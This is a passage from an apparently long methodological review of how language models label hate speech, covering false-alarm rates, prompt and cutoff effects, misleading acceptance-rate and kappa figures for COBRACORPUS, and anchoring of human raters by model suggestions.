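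### False alarms in newer models

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether GPT-3.5's successors label too many texts as hateful. HateBench tests hate speech detectors on texts that six language models wrote about 34 identity groups and that HateBench's creators labelled by hand. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, label the same texts without seeing the human labels.

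GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human label on 1,066 HateBench texts, or 13.6%. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. In most of the other disagreements, it put the text in a third category, meant for cases where the writing model had declined to answer. It missed about 8% of the hateful texts, and its false-alarm rate was about 18%. GPT-3.5's false-alarm rate on COBRACORPUS-CF was 89%, but the two rates aren't comparable. HateBench's harmless texts include many plain or positive statements, while every harmless item in COBRACORPUS-CF is a remark that would offend in another setting. These results therefore don't show how GPT-5-mini would label the professor's compliment.

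The tendency towards false alarms has persisted, though. Becker and colleagues also labelled 900 newly generated texts by hand, 100 from each of nine models. GPT-5-mini called 58 harmless texts hateful and 19 hateful texts harmless, again about three false alarms for each miss. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes by the human labellers.

GPT-5-mini disagreed with human labels on 28.9% of the original texts from OPT, an older Meta model, and 6.2% of those from GPT-3.5. Small, older models sometimes produce muddled text, which GPT-5-mini may tend to classify as hateful. Its F1 was 0.75 for texts about Asian people, 0.76 for texts about Black people and 0.96 for texts about Christians. F1 also depends on how many texts about each group are hateful, so differences in the model's accuracy may not explain the whole gap.

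OpenAI's models have largely stopped writing hateful text when prompted for it. GPT-5-nano produced no hateful texts from 1,836 prompts, and 1,521 of its answers were classified as refusals. The current gpt-3.5-turbo declined 1,043 times, compared with 355 in the original study. Anyone who tried to rebuild ToxiGen with these models would mostly collect refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, still wrote 1,253 hateful texts from the same number of prompts.

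### How the question changes the error rate

A model's false-alarm rate also depends on how researchers ask for the verdict. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 77,788 comments that people had labelled harmless. The comments came from Social Bias Frames, the hate-speech collection IsHate, and Civil Comments, a set of reader comments on news sites. GPT-4o-mini sorted them by whether they contained an offensive word. GPT-4o then judged each one twice, first with a yes or no and then with a toxicity rating from 1 to 5. The table pools the three datasets.

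| Rule for calling a comment toxic | False alarms, offensive word present | False alarms, no offensive word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers "yes" | 50% | 6.6% |
| Rating of 3 or more | 73% | 16% |
| Rating of 4 or more | 32% | 1.9% |

Swearwords clearly contribute to false alarms, but harmless comments without an offensive word are so common that they made up 42% of the false alarms under the yes-or-no question. The choice of cutoff mattered even more. Moving it by one point changed the false-alarm rate for comments without offensive words from 1.9% to 16%. A dataset builder who reports only that GPT-4o labelled the texts therefore leaves out the cutoff, which can change the error rate eightfold.

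To find out what else sets off false alarms, Wang and colleagues had models imagine who would write a comment and in what situation. GPT-4 Turbo placed "Silence would suit you better" in a heated argument on an online forum. It attributed a jibe at hunters to an animal-rights activist. The researchers then measured how far the imagined scene moved towards a topic. For each comment they computed

g = similarity(topic, scene) − similarity(topic, comment)

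where similarity is a score for how close two texts are in meaning. The index for a topic is the share of comments with a positive g minus the share with a negative g. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the model tends to add the topic. The researchers compared the index for comments that a model had wrongly flagged with the index for harmless comments that it had judged correctly.

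In all three models tested (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B), scenes for the wrongly flagged comments drifted more towards argument, conspiracy theories and politics. Race made little difference. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged fewer comments than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its scenes for those comments drifted more. Wang and colleagues sensibly don't treat the scenes as the models' reasons for flagging comments, since a model can write a scene that had no effect on its decision.

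They therefore ran a more direct experiment, putting a short introduction such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented" before each of 5,000 harmless comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 0.98% of the comments with a neutral introduction, 1.36% with a Democrat as the speaker and 2.14% with a Republican. For GPT-4 Turbo the three rates were 0.60%, 0.60% and 0.76%, and for Llama-3.1 8B they were 5.56%, 5.74% and 6.62%. The changes are small in absolute terms, and GPT-4 Turbo's is close to what chance could produce, but the comments were identical each time. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, naming politics as the topic and a Republican as the speaker more than doubled the false alarms compared with the neutral introduction, which named neither. Changing only "Democrat" to "Republican" raised them by more than half. The contexts in COBRACORPUS, which GPT-3.5 made up, are also short descriptions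 of a situation and the people in it.

These results come from 2023 and 2024 models. Wang and colleagues compared eleven models, and the larger ones in each group generally raised fewer false alarms, so current models may well do better.

### Counterspeech and reclaimed slurs

Error rates are much higher on counterspeech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) evaluated three open-weight models on HateCheck, a set of 3,901 short texts designed to test 29 specific abilities. The models were given various definitions of hate speech, or none, and classified each text as hateful or not. The table shows the average share of harmless texts that each model called hateful.

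| Harmless text | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns hate speech and quotes it | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Condemns hate speech and refers to it | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | 71% | 5% | 48% |
| Says something positive about a group | 15% | 3% | 4% |

Mistral misclassified only 5% of the texts with reclaimed slurs, but it also missed 39% of the texts that use slurs hatefully, compared with 5% for Llama-3. Mistral seems less likely to label slurs as hateful in general, without being much better at telling the two uses apart. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL as their student, so the student started from a model that confuses quoting hate with expressing it.

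A more detailed definition of hate speech in the prompt reduces some errors and increases others. Melis and colleagues added an exception for attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. With this definition, Mistral's error rate on harmless texts that resemble hate speech fell from 35% with no definition to 23%, but its error rate on indirectly worded hate rose from 19% to 27%. Llama-3's error rate on the harmless texts was lower with no definition (48%) than with any of the detailed definitions that the researchers analysed for this group.

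These three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. Commercial moderation services made similar errors. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five of these services in 2024 for *Lost in Moderation*, and all five over-flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. In the worst case, Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

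Becker and colleagues found a similar problem when they retested detection software in 2026. Perspective, a Google service that scores toxicity, correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that begins "Gay people are awesome". The problem was absent from the original study's results. The researchers blame the cutoffs they chose, which gave the best overall F1 but worked badly for texts about gay people.

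Besides over-flagging harmless posts, models often miss hate that contains no slur. In Hartmann and colleagues' tests on short, explicit posts, OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless posts and missed 9% of the hateful ones. On Social Bias Frames, where the offence is often implied, it wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless posts and missed 53% of the hateful ones. The same software can therefore show opposite faults depending on whether the dataset contains crude or subtle remarks.

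### Explanations that overstate the offence

Most of these studies count wrong verdicts, but a verdict can be right while the explanation exaggerates. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, had people assess both verdicts and explanations. Their system looks up words in a dictionary of derogatory terms and has a language model decide how the text uses them. Separately, the model looks for attacks on a group that use no such term, and the system merges the results into one explanation. They ran it with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and with smaller models from the Llama family. Eighteen people who work with organisations concerned with hate speech and online safety judged 1,600 tweets and the system's explanations.

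With Claude, precision was 0.92 in English and 0.96 in French but 0.75 in Greek, so a quarter of the Greek flags disagreed with the majority label. Claude's explanations also rated lowest in Greek, averaging 3.35 on a five-point scale for content, compared with 4.24 in English and 4.45 in French. The researchers attributed much of the lower Greek rating to explanations of wrong verdicts, in which the models added details to justify the flag.

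Raters who gave an explanation a low score could say what was wrong with it. For Claude, irrelevant information made up 53% of the complaints in English and 55% in Greek, while in French 76% were about length. Raters almost never chose "incorrect details", which accounted for under 2% of the Greek complaints and none of the English or French ones. Invention may be rarer in this system than in GPT-3.5's work, perhaps because the model can rely on the dictionary. Raters may also have marked some invented details as irrelevant, since a detail that has nothing to do with the tweet could well be made up.

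Some raters also wrote that the explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. Liartis and colleagues say that this happened occasionally but give no count, so an error rate can't be calculated. The exaggeration is consistent with the system's general tendency to flag borderline texts.

The team could fix some errors with instructions. Early versions flagged quotations, including news headlines, but this seemed to stop once the team instructed the model to discount quoted speech. Errors with reclaimed slurs were harder to fix. Claude had written the dictionary's descriptions from Wiktionary entries, which don't always reflect current usage, and it often described reclaimed uses as derogatory. The researchers corrected such entries where they could and told the models to be careful with them. But people reviewed only a tenth of the English and French entries, so some of these descriptions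 probably remain and can mislead the model whenever the word appears.

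## How raters check the annotations and what an acceptance rate shows

Dataset builders usually summarize such errors with an acceptance rate, the share of checked annotations that raters judge likely, plausible or correct. The rate was 97% for the explanations in COBRACORPUS. Yet GPT-3.5, which generated those explanations, labeled about 89% of the harmless remarks in the counterfactual test as offensive. Both figures can be right because the raters who checked the explanations answered a lenient question about a sample that probably contained few harmless remarks.

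### The questions behind the 97%

Zhou and colleagues checked contexts and explanations separately. To check the contexts, they randomly selected 500 statements and showed each one, with its context, to three raters. The raters used four-point scales to score how well the situation set the scene and how realistic the situation, the speaker and the listener seemed. At least two of the three raters found 92% of the contexts plausible, and 1% were rated completely implausible or gibberish. Others were unlikely but possible, such as a mayor saying in public that Black people are not human. Zhou and colleagues kept these because rare situations do occur. They don't say how they combined the separate answers into one verdict on each context.

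To check the explanations, three raters reviewed each of 567 randomly drawn frames. They saw the statement, its context and what GPT-3.5 had written in the seven explanation fields, and judged each field "very likely", "somewhat likely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". Each field also had a box for a better answer, with opening words such as "The speaker was trying to" already filled in. Typing an answer takes longer than clicking "somewhat likely", so the box may have discouraged some rejections, although raters seem to have been free to leave it empty.

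In five of the fields, raters could also choose "None", for instance if a remark had no target. In the offensiveness field this option read "None/Harmless", and choosing it was the most direct way to object that GPT-3.5 had mistaken an innocent remark for an offensive one. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many raters chose it or whether it counted as a rejection. The implication field had no such option, so a rater who thought a remark implied nothing bad could only call GPT-3.5's version unlikely.

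The 97% is a majority acceptance rate, meaning that at least two of the three raters called the explanation likely. The unanimous acceptance rate, which requires all three, was 84%.

### Two kappas from the same votes

Two raters gave the same answer 75.37% of the time for contexts and 89.10% of the time for explanations. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Zhou and colleagues subtract it with free-marginal kappa:

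κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of rater pairs that agree, and k is the number of possible answers, all of which the formula treats as equally likely by chance. With k = 2, it gives the published values:

- contexts: (0.7537 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.507
- explanations: (0.8910 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.782

With k = 4, the results would have been 0.672 and 0.855, so the researchers must have merged the four-point scale into two answers before measuring agreement. This means "somewhat likely" counted the same as "very likely".

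The published percentages also imply roughly how the raters voted. If three raters are unanimous, all three pairs of raters agree, and if they split two to one, only one pair does. For 89.10% of pairs to agree, the raters must have been unanimous on about 83.7% of the explanations. Practically all of these were unanimous acceptances, so the three raters almost never all rejected the same explanation. The implication about radical feminists is one of the rare cases. About 84% of explanations therefore received three votes to accept, 13% received two, and nearly all of the remaining 3% received one. The average rater accepted about 93.7% of the explanations.

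Two raters who each accepted 93.7% of explanations at random would agree about 88% of the time. The actual raters agreed barely more often, 89.10% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure that calculates chance agreement from how often raters give each answer, would be about 0.1 instead of 0.782.

Both values are correct. Free-marginal kappa is high because the raters nearly always gave the same answer, and Fleiss' kappa is low because they seldom rejected the same explanations. When one rater rejected an explanation, a second rater also rejected it only about one time in six. Zhou and colleagues suggest that raters had different standards for a good explanation. Or one careful rater may have noticed a fault that the other two missed, in which case the majority rule kept the fault in the data. The uninformative "melting pot" explanation, for example, passed by two votes to one.

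Raters were more divided over the contexts than one would guess from the 92%. By the same arithmetic, at most about 63% of contexts can have received all three votes, if the agreement figure refers to the same yes-or-no judgement.

### From 567 frames to 32,582

The observed rate of 97% comes from a sample of 567 frames, so the rate for the whole corpus is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the standard Wilson method, is 95.3% to 98.1%. At a 3% failure rate, about 980 of the 32,582 frames in the corpus would fail the same check, and the interval gives a range of about 610 to 1,550.

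This calculation treats the 97% as a share of frames, but Zhou and colleagues probably counted single fields. They later had raters judge a student model's explanations for 100 frames in the same way, and they reported an acceptance rate of 75.46%, which can't be a share of 100 whole frames. The corpus has 228,074 field entries, so a 3% failure rate would mean about 6,800 rejected entries. (Treating the sample as 3,969 separate fields would narrow the interval to about half a point either way. But fields in the same frame share a statement and a context, so 567 is the safer number to use.)

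The share of frames with at least one rejected field depends on how the rejections are spread. The table assumes each of the seven fields has the same failure rate.

| How the rejections fall | A majority rejects 3% of each field | At least one rater rejects 16% of each field |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same frames | 3% of frames | 16% of frames |
| Independently of each other | 19% | 70% |
| Spread over as many frames as possible | 21% | 100% |

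The middle row comes from 1 − 0.97⁷ = 0.192 and 1 − 0.84⁷ = 0.705. The true figures are probably lower, because a mistake about the target would often make the implication and the reactions wrong too. Still, someone who reads "97%" is unlikely to expect that nearly one frame in five could contain a field most raters reject.

A random sample also gives little information about small parts of a corpus. If ToxiGen's 13 groups were equally common in the sample, each would appear in about 44 of the 567 frames. One rejection among 44 is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 12%, so the check can't show whether GPT-3.5 explained remarks about one group worse than remarks about another. The sample can also miss rare errors. If a fault appeared in none of the 567 frames, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence would be roughly 3/567, so it could still affect up to about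 170 frames in the corpus.

### Why GPT-3.5 passed this check

Sampling error is too small to explain the gap between the 97% and the counterfactual test result. A more important reason is that every checked statement had the tag "offensive", and a model that calls everything offensive does well on such a sample. If 3.4% of the statements in the sample were harmless, and GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 89% of those but made no other mistakes, its verdicts would still be right 97% of the time.

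Harmless remarks may have been more common than that, since raters in the ToxiGen study confirmed only about two-thirds of the toxic labels, though the invented contexts could have made some mild statements offensive. One field may also have a rate well below 97%, because that figure appears to pool all seven fields. Six fields at 98% and one at 91% would average 97%, as would six at 100% and one at 79%. Zhou and colleagues don't publish a rate for each field, so raters may have accepted the offensiveness verdicts less often than the rest.

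"Likely" is also a weaker standard than "correct", because two incompatible explanations of the same remark can both be somewhat likely. A rater who thinks a compliment was probably sincere may still find it somewhat likely that the listener felt patronised, and will then accept an explanation based on that reading. Raters also saw GPT-3.5's answer before they formed their own, which can bias their judgement towards it.

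Zhou and colleagues' experiments show how lenient the question was. They trained one version of their student model without any contexts, so it wrote its explanations from the statement alone. Raters answering the same questions as before unanimously accepted 66.54% of these explanations on 100 frames, compared with 75.46% for the version trained and tested with contexts. On the counterfactual test, the version without contexts was 50% accurate, the same as guessing, because it couldn't tell a statement's two settings apart. A model can therefore have two-thirds of its explanations unanimously accepted without knowing anything about the situation, and only the difference of about nine points between the versions reflects the use of context.

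### Realism and quality ratings

The meaning of an acceptance rate depends on what raters were asked, and for invented contexts the usual question is whether they are realistic. Suvarna and colleagues offered three answers (very unrealistic, moderately realistic and very realistic), only one of which was a clear rejection. They kept 4,302 of GPT-4o's 5,040 contexts (two for each statement), which implies that raters checked every context. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, checked a sample and kept the whole corpus.

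Ratings of a context's realism don't measure whether a remark offends in that setting. Suvarna and colleagues had people score the offensiveness of each statement from 1 to 5, first alone and then within the invented conversation. The context changed some labels in each direction, and the researchers used the in-context scores for training and testing. A plausible but misleading context can do less damage in this design because people judge its effect directly.

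Raters more often score explanations out of five on each of several qualities. These scores mean little once averaged, because a high score for one quality can hide a low score for another. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's explanations of hateful and propagandistic memes averaged about 4 out of 5 across faithfulness, clarity, plausibility and informativeness. A model that writes clearly could reach that average with mediocre faithfulness. In *Tox-BART* (2024), GPT-3.5's explanations scored well for fluency but proved broad and unspecific on a closer reading. Liartis and colleagues scored content and fluency separately, which showed that explanations of wrong verdicts were acceptably fluent but low in content quality.

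Some rating scales can't detect a wrong label because raters treat the label as given. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) describes a plausibility rating for highlighted words in which people consider whether they would choose similar words to justify the given label. In one of their checks, Nghiem and Daumé had raters score how persuasively an explanation justified its chosen label and how well it fitted that label's definition, but a well-argued explanation for a wrong label can score highly on either measure.

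In *HateMirage*, Kasu, Biradar and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-4's explanations of hateful comments in two ways. Their dataset contains 4,530 comments based on false rumours, and GPT-4 stated the target, intent and implication of each. Two people rated the explanations for 100 comments on a scale of 1 to 5. Trained annotators also wrote their own explanations of 500 comments, and software measured how close GPT-4's were to theirs in meaning.

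| Field | Typical rating out of 5 | Average similarity to the human version | Records above 90% similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 to 5 | 0.75 | 208 of 500 |
| Intent | About 4 | 0.70 | 7 of 500 |
| Implication | 3 to 4 | 0.58 | 0 of 500 |

People rated GPT-4's statements of intent about 4 out of 5, but their own explanations were almost never very close to them. GPT-4's statements may still be right, because a comment can have several fair explanations and the similarity score also depends on wording. Kasu and colleagues don't report how similar two people's explanations are, which one would need to know to interpret the score. The comparison does show that a good rating is weak evidence that a person would have given the same explanation.

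### Preferences and forced choices

Raters can instead compare two explanations and say which they prefer. This is easy to do, but people's preferences depend on style as well as accuracy. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) compared GPT-4o's notes on wording that demeans disabled people in seven short stories with notes compiled from disabled annotators' answers. Just over 100 other disabled people then judged both sets, believing that an AI had written each. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with each set equally often, 72.3% of the time. But when asked which annotator was better overall, 43.9% chose GPT-4o, 23.4% chose the human notes, and the rest had no preference.

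Participants liked the AI's consistency and accessible style. GPT-4o's overall analysis used bullet points, while the human version read more like an essay. GPT-4o also drafted the summaries of the human answers, which the researchers then edited, so the comparison isn't purely between people and a machine. The sentence ratings don't support the conclusion that GPT-4o was clearly the better annotator, though anyone who saw only the preference result would think so.

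A preference also shows only which explanation raters thought was better, and that explanation may still be wrong. Nghiem and Daumé asked raters which of two explanations better suited content moderation, one from a model trained on HateCOT and the other from the same model without that training. Both explanations in each pair gave the same label, so raters could sometimes have been choosing the better argument for a wrong label. Five raters judged each of 150 posts, 50 for each of three models. For COT-T5-XL, the trained version won 75.2% of the votes but 88% of the posts by majority, so counting majorities can make a preference look stronger than it is. For Llama 13B, the trained version won 54.4% of 250 votes, which is close enough to half that it could be chance.

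These results concern the student models. Nghiem and Daumé's initial check of GPT-3.5's own explanations was less formal. They read 20 explanations from each of the eight source datasets and adjusted the prompts until they were satisfied, and they did not publish an acceptance rate.

An option to reject every explanation makes a preference question more informative. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) had a model explain indirectly misogynistic posts with and without background material from sources such as Wikipedia and feminist books. Two of the researchers compared the explanations without knowing which system had written each one. They could answer "Tie" if no explanation was clearly best and "None" if all were incorrect. They also scored faithfulness, giving 2 to an explanation that identified the hidden assumption and had clear support, 1 to a vague or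 partial explanation, and 0 to one that was unsupported or contained invented material.

The two researchers agreed more on faithfulness (kappa 0.505 in Italian and 0.454 in English) than on preference (0.286 and 0.333). After they discussed their disagreements and judged those cases again, agreement rose to 0.925 in Italian and 0.702 in English. The later figures show that the two could settle on a shared reading of the guidelines, but the earlier ones are a better guide to how closely two people would agree when judging new explanations independently.

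The counterfactual test made raters choose between a statement's two settings. They couldn't answer by calling everything somewhat likely, and a rater who ignored the settings would be right only half the time. But the choice only ranks the two settings. The statement might be harmless in both or offensive in both, so the test also needed a separate rating for each setting.

Narrow questions with checkable answers avoid many of these difficulties. For *HateXScore* (2026), three experts with moderation experience judged 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. They recorded whether each explanation quoted relevant text, whether the quotation affected the verdict and whether the explanation named the right group. Asking about the group would have exposed GPT-3.5's mistake about the joke on white people and pets. Half of the 600 explanations were for the non-hateful category, so the experts also checked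 how the model explains harmless posts.

### Blind annotation in the Persian benchmark

The most demanding check is blind annotation, in which people label the texts without seeing the model's answers and researchers then compare the results. Kalhor and colleagues did this for 100 of the 1,200 texts in their Persian benchmark, 25 from each of four categories: offensive language, hate speech, dangerous speech and not harmful. Two native speakers, both computer engineering students, followed the same instructions as Gemini. They could not see Gemini's answers or each other's and were not allowed to use AI tools.

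The first author settled the two annotators' disagreements to produce the reference labels. The table compares the annotators with each other and Gemini with the reference labels. F1 is pooled over all labels, and similarity measures closeness in meaning on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Step | Annotators with each other | Gemini with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Category (share of texts) | 81% | 89% |
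| Target group (F1) | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| Basis of identity, such as religion (F1) | 66.3 | 88.2 |
| Rhetorical tactic (F1) | 74.9 | 90.1 |
| Moral values (F1) | 77.2 | 92.0 |
| Severity (weighted kappa) | 0.822 | 0.955 |
| Story the post promotes (similarity) | 58.8 | 64.9 |
| Likely impact (similarity) | 66.4 | 68.1 |

The 89% follows from Gemini's average precision of 89.0%, because the sample contained equal numbers of texts from each of Gemini's categories. Kalhor and colleagues don't state it directly. With 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 94%.

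The table also shows how similar the two annotators' accounts are to each other, a comparison that HateMirage lacks. Gemini's account of a post's story has a similarity of 64.9 to the reference, while the annotators' accounts had a similarity of only 58.8 to each other. Much of the difference between Gemini's account and the reference is therefore normal variation in how people describe a post. The level of agreement also depends on the measure. The annotators chose exactly the same severity level for only 61.8% of texts, but their weighted kappa was 0.822 because that measure gives partial credit for choosing a neighbouring level.

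At every step, Gemini matched the reference better than the annotators matched each other. It may have applied the definitions more consistently than the annotators, who were two students with little experience. Gemini's answers may also have influenced the first author, who chose between the two annotators when they disagreed. Kalhor and colleagues don't say whether the first author could see those answers at that point.

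The category labels show how much room there was for this. The annotators agreed on 81 texts and disagreed on 19, while Gemini matched the reference on 89. Even if Gemini was right on all 81 undisputed texts, it must have matched the first author's decision on at least 8 of the 19 disputed ones. A random choice between the two annotators would also match Gemini on about half of the disputed texts if Gemini always gave one of their two answers, so 8 matches wouldn't be suspicious in themselves. But the number of matches rises by one for each undisputed text that Gemini got wrong. Comparing Gemini with each annotator separately would avoid the problem, because both worked blind.

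Despite this uncertainty, the design gives better evidence about verdicts than the COBRACORPUS check. The annotators chose the labels themselves, and Gemini had called a quarter of the texts harmless, so the check could find missed offences as well as false alarms. It also took more work per text, which is probably why the sample was much smaller.

### What a report of a check should state

A reader can interpret an acceptance rate only with some further information, most of which costs nothing to publish:

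- the exact question and answer options, and which answers counted as acceptance
- whether the rate counts whole annotations or single fields, with a separate rate for each field
- how the researchers drew the sample, and how many harmless cases it contained by human judgement, with separate results for them
- the number of items at each vote count, from which readers can calculate whichever kappa they prefer
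- what the raters had seen before they answered, and what the person who settled disagreements had seen
- how well people agree with each other on the same task, before any discussion
- whether the researchers removed, corrected or kept the annotations that failed

Zhou and colleagues published more detail about their human checks than most papers do. They included the rating forms and reported pairwise agreement to two decimal places, which readers need to recalculate kappa or work out how the raters' votes were split. The most useful additions would be the acceptance rate for the offensiveness field alone and the number of times raters chose "None/Harmless".

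## How seeing the model's answer changes the rater's judgement

The raters who checked COBRACORPUS saw GPT-3.5's explanations first. People who see a suggested answer tend to end up closer to it than they otherwise would, an effect called anchoring. Researchers can't detect anchoring from an acceptance rate when every rater has seen the answer. To measure it, they also need judgements of the same texts from people who haven't.

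### Opposite explanations of the same tweet

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, ran such a comparison on hate speech. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied false alarms in GPT-4o.) The researchers took 100 tweets from HateXplain, a dataset in which three people had labelled each post. A quarter had three votes for "hateful", a quarter had three for "normal", and half had split votes. They asked GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not, so one of the two explanations always contradicted the majority label. They also collected longer versions with step-by-step reasoning, and a description of each tweet's context that gave no verdict.

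The 2,400 respondents were crowd workers living in the United States. Each tweet had eight versions, one without an explanation and seven with different explanations or pairs of explanations, and three people judged each version. This makes 2,400 judgements, so each person seems to have judged a single tweet. They rated the tweet's hatefulness from 1 to 5, and those who saw an explanation also rated its quality. The table gives the average hatefulness ratings, grouped by the tweets' original majority label.

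| What the raters saw | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both of these | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Why it is hateful, step by step | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Why it is not hateful, step by step | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step versions | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

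GPT-3's short explanations had a large effect on ratings of the tweets that the original annotators had considered non-hateful. Raters who read an explanation of why these tweets were hateful gave them 3.64, and raters who read an explanation of why they were not gave them 2.73. This 0.91 difference is larger than the 0.80 difference between hateful and non-hateful tweets when raters saw no explanation.

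Raters also had trouble recognising the wrong explanation when a tweet was not hateful. They scored the short explanation of why the tweet was hateful at 3.49 out of 5 for soundness and the correct one at 3.14. For hateful tweets, they gave the correct explanation 3.70 and the wrong one 2.35. Wang and colleagues point out that many of the non-hateful tweets contain slurs, which makes it harder to write a convincing explanation of why they are harmless. The raters' difficulty with non-hateful tweets is a serious weakness for checking machine-written annotations, because GPT-3.5's most common mistake in the counterfactual test was calling harmless remarks offensive.

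One tweet tells its reader to ban the Nazis before worrying about what the writer tweets. Three people who saw no explanation rated its hatefulness 2, 2 and 4. GPT-3's short explanation was that the tweet is hateful because it downplays the severity of Nazi ideology, which is close to the opposite of what the tweet says. The three people who read this explanation gave ratings of 4, 1 and 4, so the majority changed from non-hateful to hateful.

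Wang and colleagues report that explanations led raters to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets overall. They counted ratings of 1 or 2 as non-hateful and 4 or 5 as hateful, and called a tweet misclassified if the majority of its three raters differed from the majority of three people who had seen no explanation. But two groups of three people would disagree about some tweets even if neither saw an explanation, particularly here, where the original annotators had disagreed about half the tweets. The experiment had no second group without explanations, so some unknown part of the 20% is ordinary disagreement. Context descriptions barely changed the average rating of hateful tweets, yet many of those tweets still switched to non-hateful, which also suggests that some switches are ordinary disagreement. The shifts in average ratings are therefore better evidence of anchoring than the 20% figure.

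The experiment used one old model and tweets with many slurs. Even without an explanation, raters gave the "non-hateful" tweets an average of 3.16, slightly above the middle of the scale, so some of the supposedly wrong explanations may have been defensible. Explanations from a 2026 model could be more persuasive, more accurate, or both.

### Suggested labels for community conversations

A suggested label can have a strong effect even without an explanation. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 annotators, who produced over 7,000 annotations. The annotators worked mainly on 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. They decided which of 20 labels applied to each excerpt, such as "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines. These labels depend on interpretation, as labels for offensive speech do.

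Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group saw only the excerpt. The others also saw GPT-4's labels in one of three formats: a list of suggested tags, the same list described as coming from AI, or labels already highlighted on the form. For each excerpt, the researchers calculated

R = |A ∩ H| / |A|

where A is the set of labels GPT-4 suggested and H is the set the annotators chose. R is therefore the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also gave. The table shows the average, with a range for the three formats.

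| Annotators who had to choose a label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI evidently did little to reduce their influence, since overlap with the suggestions was at least 81% in every format. Highlighting the labels on the form increased unanimity the most, and 38% of GPT-4's labels were then chosen by all five annotators.

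The suggestions didn't save time either. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them. The assisted groups may have spent some of the extra time answering a question, which only they were asked, about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident than the others and thought they understood the task better. But the groups did not differ significantly on questions that tested basic understanding, so a rater's confidence is poor evidence that a check worked.

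Anchoring also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Without suggestions, annotators applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the personal motives for health decisions. When GPT-4's suggestions were shown as a plain list, annotators applied the label to 19 excerpts, and it tied for second most common.

The effect on GPT-4's measured performance was just as large. Its answers were the same in both comparisons, but its average F1 was 0.47 against reference labels from people who had worked without suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, whose F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

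The suggestions may have improved the annotations by drawing attention to labels that people would otherwise have overlooked among the 20 options. The experiment can't show whether this happened because it has no expert labels to compare with. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4 may apply some labels in a different sense from people. For "health education and support", GPT-4's F1 was 0.20 against unassisted annotators and 0.76 against assisted ones. Whichever explanation is right, the reviewed labels can't serve as an independent test of GPT-4, because its suggestions helped produce them.

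### Why raters then agree with each other

When several raters see the same suggestion, they also move closer to each other. Suppose each rater copies the suggestion with probability a and otherwise judges independently. Let P be the rate at which two independent raters agree, and q the rate at which an independent rater agrees with the model. The new rate of agreement between two raters is

P′ = a² + 2a(1 − a)q + (1 − a)²P

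The first term covers pairs in which both raters copy and so always agree, the second covers pairs in which only one copies, and the third covers pairs in which neither does. If P and q are both 0.6 and raters copy half the time, P′ is 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.70. For a yes-or-no question, free-marginal kappa doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, although nobody has judged any text more carefully. The result doesn't depend on whether the suggestions are right.

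Kappa can't correct for agreement that comes from raters seeing the same suggestion. A high value normally suggests that raters reached the same answer independently, but these raters didn't. The same doubt applies to the kappa of 0.782 for the COBRACORPUS explanations.

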